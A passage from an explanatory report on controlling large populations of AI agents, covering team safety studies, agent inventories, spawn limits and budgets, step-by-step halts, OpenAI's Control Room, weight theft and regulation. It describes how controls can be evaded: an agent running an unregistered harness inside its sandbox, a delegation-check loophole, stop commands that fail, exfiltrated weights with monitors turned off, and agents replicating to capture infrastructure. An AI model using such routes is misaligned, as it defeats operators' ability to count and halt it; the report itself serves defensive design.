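The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and none makes sure the whole is safe. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results, and tried to fix them. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, and for 16% on the news task, which was not statistically significant. The researchers observed the behaviours and didn't assign them at random,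 so even the 84% doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

Group chats and reviews by other agents, including safety reviews, didn't reliably help. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. On the sepsis task, this raised the team's safety score by 26 points, averaged over the models. A safety specification that the manager wrote at the start raised it by 15 points, and both together raised it by 32, compared with 24 for replacing the team with one agent. On the news task, both together raised the score by 8.5 points, less than the 12 points from using a single agent. All the models were Anthropic's, and the tasks were built to force a trade-off, so the gap between teams and single agents may be smaller in ordinary work.

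### A separate agent for each person

The agents in those teams had a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each work for a different person but use the same limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared such teams with a coordinator, one agent that serves everyone. For three of the settings, the table shows the results of coordinators and of teams whose agents could send messages:

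| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared token budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Fully booked clinic, urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

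In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

The causes varied. With the shared budget, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the request reached its context in time in only 47–67% of cases.

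Different failures needed different remedies. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings with a rule that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of reruns with the rule and 46% without it. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference to the bookings, although a lead did help with the shared budget. In the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day, along with other advice, raised the Opus 5 team to 95.3%, above its coordinator.

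The comparison favours the coordinator somewhat because it receives everyone's requests in one context. In practice, people may not want to share their data with a common agent, and strangers' agents may interact without anyone in charge of them all. An operator who controls the shared resource can still build in rules like the one for unread messages.

### When to use identical agents and when to mix them

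Identical agents are easier to test than a mix of different models. A rare fault can take tens of thousands of test tasks to find, and a fleet of ten different models needs ten times as many. Once the operator finds the fault, engineers can reproduce it on any copy with the same context and settings, and one correction can fix every copy. In a mixed fleet, they first have to find out which models have the fault, and a correction for one may not work for another.

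Whether running one model is safer also depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If the whole fleet runs on one model, there is a 1% chance that every agent has the flaw. If the operator divides the fleet equally among ten models with independent flaws, the chance that at least one model is flawed rises to 9.6%, but usually only a tenth of the agents are then affected. On average, 1% of agents have a flaw in both cases. A single model is safer if one bad agent can do all the damage, for example by publishing instructions for a weapon. But if the danger is that everything fails at once, as when agents run all of a hospital's services, a mixture is safer.

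Measurements of shared errors suggest that real models are less independent than this example assumes. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the result shows that the models ranked applicants similarly.

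Mixing models helps with numerical estimates, because models that guess too high can offset those that guess too low. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, combining five small models from different developers gave an average error 26% smaller than that of the group's average member, and did better than the best of the five. But on questions with one right answer, a mixed group did worse than its strongest member.

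Diversity also matters among reviewers. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that reviewers with the same training may agree only because they are all wrong in the same way. An operator can run identical workers, which are cheap to serve and test, and check them with the most accurate monitor available. If two monitors are about equally good, the operator can pick the one from a different model family than the workers. Checks that don't rely on a model's judgement, such as running the finished program on real data, can catch mistakes that every available model would make.

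## Counting, limiting and halting a large population of agents

When reviewers find a fault that many agents share, the operator has to locate and stop them. This requires an up-to-date list of all agents that shows who started each one, what it is allowed to do and which other agents it has started.

### Keeping an inventory

The common protocols for agents don't provide such a list. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identities, points out that the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects them to each other, define how agents communicate but not who they are. When one agent hands a task to another, neither protocol verifies the first agent's authority, limits the second agent's permissions or records the handover. An operator can fill the gap by giving each instance an identifier when it starts and storing a few facts with it:

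| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Parent instance | Finding all the descendants of a faulty agent |
| Original task and responsible person | Asking what the agent was supposed to do |
| Permissions and expiry time | Deciding how urgent a halt is |
| Model, adapter and prompt versions | Finding every agent that a bad update reached |
| Sandbox and credentials | Knowing what else to stop |

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to a responsible person, from delegation, which gives the agent certain permissions for a limited time. After the permissions expire, the operator still has to know whom to ask about the agent's earlier actions.

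Agents are hard to count because most of them aren't generating text at any given moment. Sessions on vLLM's DeepSeek system seem to generate text about a fifth of the time, so 10,000 open sessions would produce only about 2,000 simultaneous requests. Other agents exist only as saved histories, which someone could resume at any time, and 10,000 of these fit into about 5 gigabytes. An operator who counts only active requests misses most of the agents that could act within the next hour.

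In *InterSAGE* (2026), an agent that needs a helper has to request one from a central service. The service checks the certificates of the requesting agent (the parent) and all its ancestors, limits the length of that chain, and gives the helper no permission that the parent lacks. The helper's certificate can't outlast the parent's, and revoking the parent's certificate revokes those of all its descendants.

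*NostrAgent* (2026) uses no central service. Whoever receives a request follows the signed records back to the first one and checks every link. But an empty list of resources means "no restriction" in this system, and each check compares only neighbouring links. Suppose the first agent may use one code repository, the second has an empty list, and the third lists every repository in the company. Both checks pass, although the third agent should have access to only one repository.

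Identity records add little data or delay. In *AIP*'s tests, each handover added 340 to 380 bytes to an agent's credential, and the checks took 0.086% of the response time of a real team of agents. The inventory is complete only if agents can't start others without registering them. If an agent's sandbox contains a key to the model's server, the agent can run a second harness inside the sandbox, and the server will attribute the new agent's requests to the old one. The operator can prevent this by keeping the key in a proxy outside the sandbox.

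### Spawn limits and shared budgets

If every agent starts b children and this continues for d levels, the last level has b^d agents. Counting the original agent, the whole tree has

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

agents when b is greater than one.

| Children per agent | Last of 3 levels | Last of 5 levels | Whole tree, 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 63 |
| 4 | 64 | 1,024 | 1,365 |
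| 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 111,111 |

The median number of subagents in AgentX sessions that had any was four. If every agent started ten subagents and each level took a minute to start, a single agent would lead to a total of more than 111,000 agents in five minutes, provided the hardware could hold them.

Modest limits on the number of children per agent (b) and the depth of the tree (d) still allow a large tree. With ten children per agent and three levels below the root, it can have 1,111 agents. An operator can also limit how many agents run at once under one task, but new agents can still replace finished ones indefinitely.

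A token budget shared by the whole tree limits the number of agents. If the original task gets B tokens and every new agent uses at least m, the tree cannot have more than B/m agents, whatever its shape. In the system NVIDIA describes, each agent starts with about 32,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, so a budget of 100 million tokens would allow at most about 3,125 agents. If the operator instead gave each agent a separate budget of 1 million tokens, a tree of 1,111 agents could use 1.1 billion tokens.

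The server has to enforce a shared budget before each call. Suppose 1 million tokens are left and 100 agents check the balance at once, each before a call that needs 100,000 tokens. All the checks succeed, and the agents use 10 million tokens. To prevent this, the server can reserve the most tokens a call could use and return any left over afterwards. Alternatively, each parent agent can give its children part of its own budget. This needs no central counter, but one branch may run out of tokens while another has some unused.

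A budget in dollars reflects the actual cost better than one in tokens, because cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones. At about 7 cents per coding step, $100 would pay for a total of some 1,400 steps across all the agents in the tree.

No budget can rule out serious harm, because a single short command can delete a database. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Bounded Agents that also keeps a history of each session and blocks forbidden combinations of actions. Such a rule could let an agent read customer records or send data to an outside website, but not both.

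### A halt, step by step

An operator can stop agents more or less abruptly. UK AISI's *Control Channel*, part of the manual for the institute's testing software, distinguishes draining a task, which lets work in progress finish, from pausing or cancelling it. A drained agent could continue for hours, so an emergency calls for something stricter. A complete halt has five steps:

1. The server refuses new requests from the affected agents and their descendants. It also has to refuse new sessions under the same task, because a harness may automatically try again.
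2. The server removes the agents' current requests from the batch. With continuous batching, it can do this at the next decode step, within tens of milliseconds, while other customers' agents continue.
3. The operator revokes the agents' credentials. If a service doesn't check for revoked tokens, a token keeps working there until it expires.
4. The operator pauses the sandboxes, because programs that an agent has started keep running without the model. A script that sends ten requests a second sends 36,000 in an hour. Pausing a sandbox also preserves evidence that deleting it would destroy.
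5. The operator freezes queued jobs, timers and saved sessions, any of which could restart the work later.

A controller can easily miss something when halting agents. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a controller gets confirmation that a task has been cancelled, revokes its token and sees its process end. But the task has already put a message in a remote queue, and another agent can still act on it.

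An operator who halts a task shouldn't stop everything the task has touched, because some agents may also be authorised to do other work. *VERA* (2026) describes an agent that both a scheduling agent and a billing agent have authorised. If the operator withdraws the scheduling agent's authorisation, the billing work should continue. A family tree with one parent per agent can't represent this, so the operator has to check whether each agent still has another valid authorisation.

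Zhu and Wang's method first records permanently that the task's authorisation has ended. Every service the task could use then installs a "fence", a check that rejects any further action under the old authorisation. Each service reports what it accepted before its fence was in place, and a coordinator compares messages sent with messages received to catch any still in transit. If a service gives no usable answer, the result is "indeterminate", however long the coordinator waits.

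A previously scheduled action still went through in two test runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only recorded the end of its authorisation. Fences blocked it in two other runs. The tests didn't involve real outside services, and the method can't confirm a halt at a service that offers neither a fence nor a reliable way to check.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) measured the stop controls of existing agent frameworks. According to Zhu and Wang's summary, the failures included tasks that cancellation did not stop, work that continued after a timeout, and actions that ran again. Khan proposes putting the final check outside the agent's own software.

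### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes Control Room, a central system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks every research workload that runs a model, including training, testing and data processing.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. Monitoring software sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job requests output from a model, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. Because the server caches recent permissions, the refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay. If Control Room itself fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it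 covers.

The halt takes place on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Control Room covers only research. OpenAI's public services run on a separate, more centralised system with its own shutdown procedures.

The Japanese report also mentions that OpenAI used a team of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The table estimates what a population of that size, or a hundred times larger, could do before it stops. It assumes the averages from vLLM's DeepSeek test, about 100 model calls and 44,000 output tokens per session-hour:

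| Time until output stops | Tokens, 10,000 agents | Model calls, 10,000 agents | Model calls, 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 4.3 million | 9,700 | 970,000 |
| 30 minutes | 220 million | 500,000 | 50 million |
| 2.5 hours | 1.1 billion | 2.5 million | 250 million |

If 10,000 agents all wrote continuously at 58 tokens a second and their tools took no time, they could produce 20 million tokens and make about 46,000 calls in 35 seconds. Most calls by a coding agent lead to an action, so the number of actions would be similar.

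The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, and deciding to give that order can take much longer. In the September incident, a person began to look at the alert after three minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a stricter rule in August for alerts about probable breaches of a critical security boundary. Staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI now also stops a research job automatically when monitoring detects that its model has reached the internet.

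Half an hour is still a long time for a large population, and a mistaken pause wastes little hardware time. Stopping 10,000 DeepSeek sessions for 30 minutes would waste about $550 at 11 cents per session-hour. If the server deleted their caches, it would have to process 1.2 billion tokens to resume them. At 10,000 tokens a second per chip, the roughly 470 chips serving the sessions would need about four minutes. Interrupting people's work may cost far more, but for research jobs an operator could reasonably pause first and investigate afterwards.

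Halting an agent doesn't reverse its earlier actions. Its emails remain sent, and a service that has accepted a payment may still complete it. If the agent published a harmful software package, other people may already have installed it. Zhu and Wang's method accounts for actions that services accepted before the fence but doesn't undo them.

The operator can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If every outgoing email waits for an hour in a queue that the agent cannot control, the operator can still delete it after a 30-minute investigation and a 35-second halt. A one-minute wait would help only if the monitor ordered the halt immediately. Delays suit emails and software releases better than work in which the agent needs an immediate reply.

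### The shared server as a control point

An agent can't write another token without the server that holds its model's weights, so the operator can stop 10,000 agents at that server, even if their sandboxes are in different countries and some of the harnesses ignore stop commands. The server can also count requests and enforce budgets. Running many agents on one set of weights lowers the cost of each added agent and also makes the agents easier to control.

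Sharing a server also means that one failure or attack can affect every agent on it. Someone who takes over the server can change every instance's instructions or weights, hide instances from the inventory, or halt them all. A monitor on the same server also stops when the server fails, so the operator should run the monitor elsewhere, along with a separate way to cut network access.

Control Room's rule of refusing requests when the control system fails prevents agents from running without a working stop control. But if that system were available 99.9% of the time, the agents would lose almost nine hours of operation a year. A research laboratory can tolerate that more easily than a hospital whose agents monitor patients. A better fallback for the hospital might let agents keep reading data and alerting staff but block them from changing treatment.

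### Copies on other people's hardware

These controls stop working when someone runs the weights elsewhere. The first copy of a very large model is expensive to set up. Even for someone who owns the hardware, vLLM's twelve-chip system for DeepSeek V4 Pro costs about $20,000 a month. Once it is running one session, though, it can run 255 more without additional chips.

Some ways an agent can replicate are therefore much riskier than others. If it starts another session on the same server, the operator can count the new agent and stop it. If it copies its harness and history to an outside computer, the new agent still has to send requests to the original server, where the operator can refuse them. The operator loses the ability to halt the new agent only if the original agent also obtains the weights and enough chips to run them. One failure that Reid and colleagues examine is a population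 of agents that replicates and captures shared infrastructure.

The size of the weights offers some protection against theft. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights take up 0.8 terabytes, as much as about 1.6 million saved agent histories, but someone could still copy them in 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the operator limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 1 megabyte a second, copying would take more than nine days, giving monitoring software more time to detect it. A thief who succeeds can turn off the monitors, remove the spawn limits and run hundreds of agents on the first cluster. Changing passwords afterwards doesn't help, because the thief no longer needs the developer's server.

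With open weights, anyone can download the model without having to steal it, and the developer can't count or halt the resulting agents. The hardware requirement also restricts only the use of very large models, since a model with 32 billion weights fits on a single H100 and smaller ones run on laptops. As smaller models improve, people can run increasingly capable agents without facing this barrier.

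Other people still have some control over such agents. A company that rents out chips can end a customer's access, and a bank or website can cancel an account. These steps can stop particular actions, but the agents can move to another provider or service.

### What the law counts

Current rules for the most powerful models rely largely on the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act uses a threshold of 10^26. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under these two laws.

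Neither threshold depends on how many instances of a model are running. A model above the threshold stays in the same class whether it runs one agent or a million. If the model is below the threshold, these rules may not cover it even when it runs a million agents, although those agents can perform as many operations as the thresholds specify. If a session makes 100 typical coding steps an hour, each with about 100 trillion operations on new tokens, a million sessions perform roughly 10^26 operations in a year. EU regulators can also consider a model's number of users, but one user may run a thousand agents.

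The EU's other rules are also hard to apply to agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined roles for the companies involved. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they aren't automatically high-risk, and most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues add that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office could delay intervention. A regulator would have to rely on the operator for an emergency halt.

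### Identification, customer checks and reporting

Agents could carry an identifier when they use outside services. If 1,000 agents overloaded a small website, its owner could use the identifier to report them to the operator, who could stop the whole tree of agents. But a permanent identifier would reduce privacy, because websites could combine their records of everything a person's agents do. A separate identifier for each website would prevent this, but it would also hide that the same group of agents is active on many sites.

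Criminals could leave out the identifier. Websites would have to refuse agents without one, and they would still have difficulty recognising an agent that poses as a person. There is also no settled standard. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cites several competing Internet-Drafts (working documents) on agent identity and revocation.

Customer checks would help find people who run their own copies of a model. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The companies would also have to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks, but not how many agents a customer runs. Checking only customers with at least 1,000 chips would miss anyone with 999 GB300s, enough for about 21,000 DeepSeek sessions at vLLM's rate. A threshold of twelve chips would catch much smaller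 groups, but providers would have to check many more ordinary businesses. Customers could still split their orders between providers or use their own chips.

*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked for access to GPT-5.6 to be approved customer by customer because of security concerns. Such a check can cover customers who own no chips, but not the users of open or stolen weights. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, companies that offer them to users, and the users themselves to secure the systems they control. This security requirement would not by itself produce a count of agents.

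Large providers could report inference use with little extra work, because they already record tokens for billing. A useful report would include output tokens, the highest number of simultaneous sessions and the share of work done by agents. Token totals alone could mislead, since most of an agent's input comes from the cache. Providers may object that these figures reveal their costs and customers to competitors, so a regulator might have to keep them confidential or publish only combined totals.

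A company that only rents out chips knows much less. It can measure chip-hours and electricity, but these are a poor guide to the number of agents, and it can't count sessions without access to the customer's software. Inspectors could ask for logs and check a sample with Cankaya's method of comparing rounding, but they would need access to some prompts and to the model.
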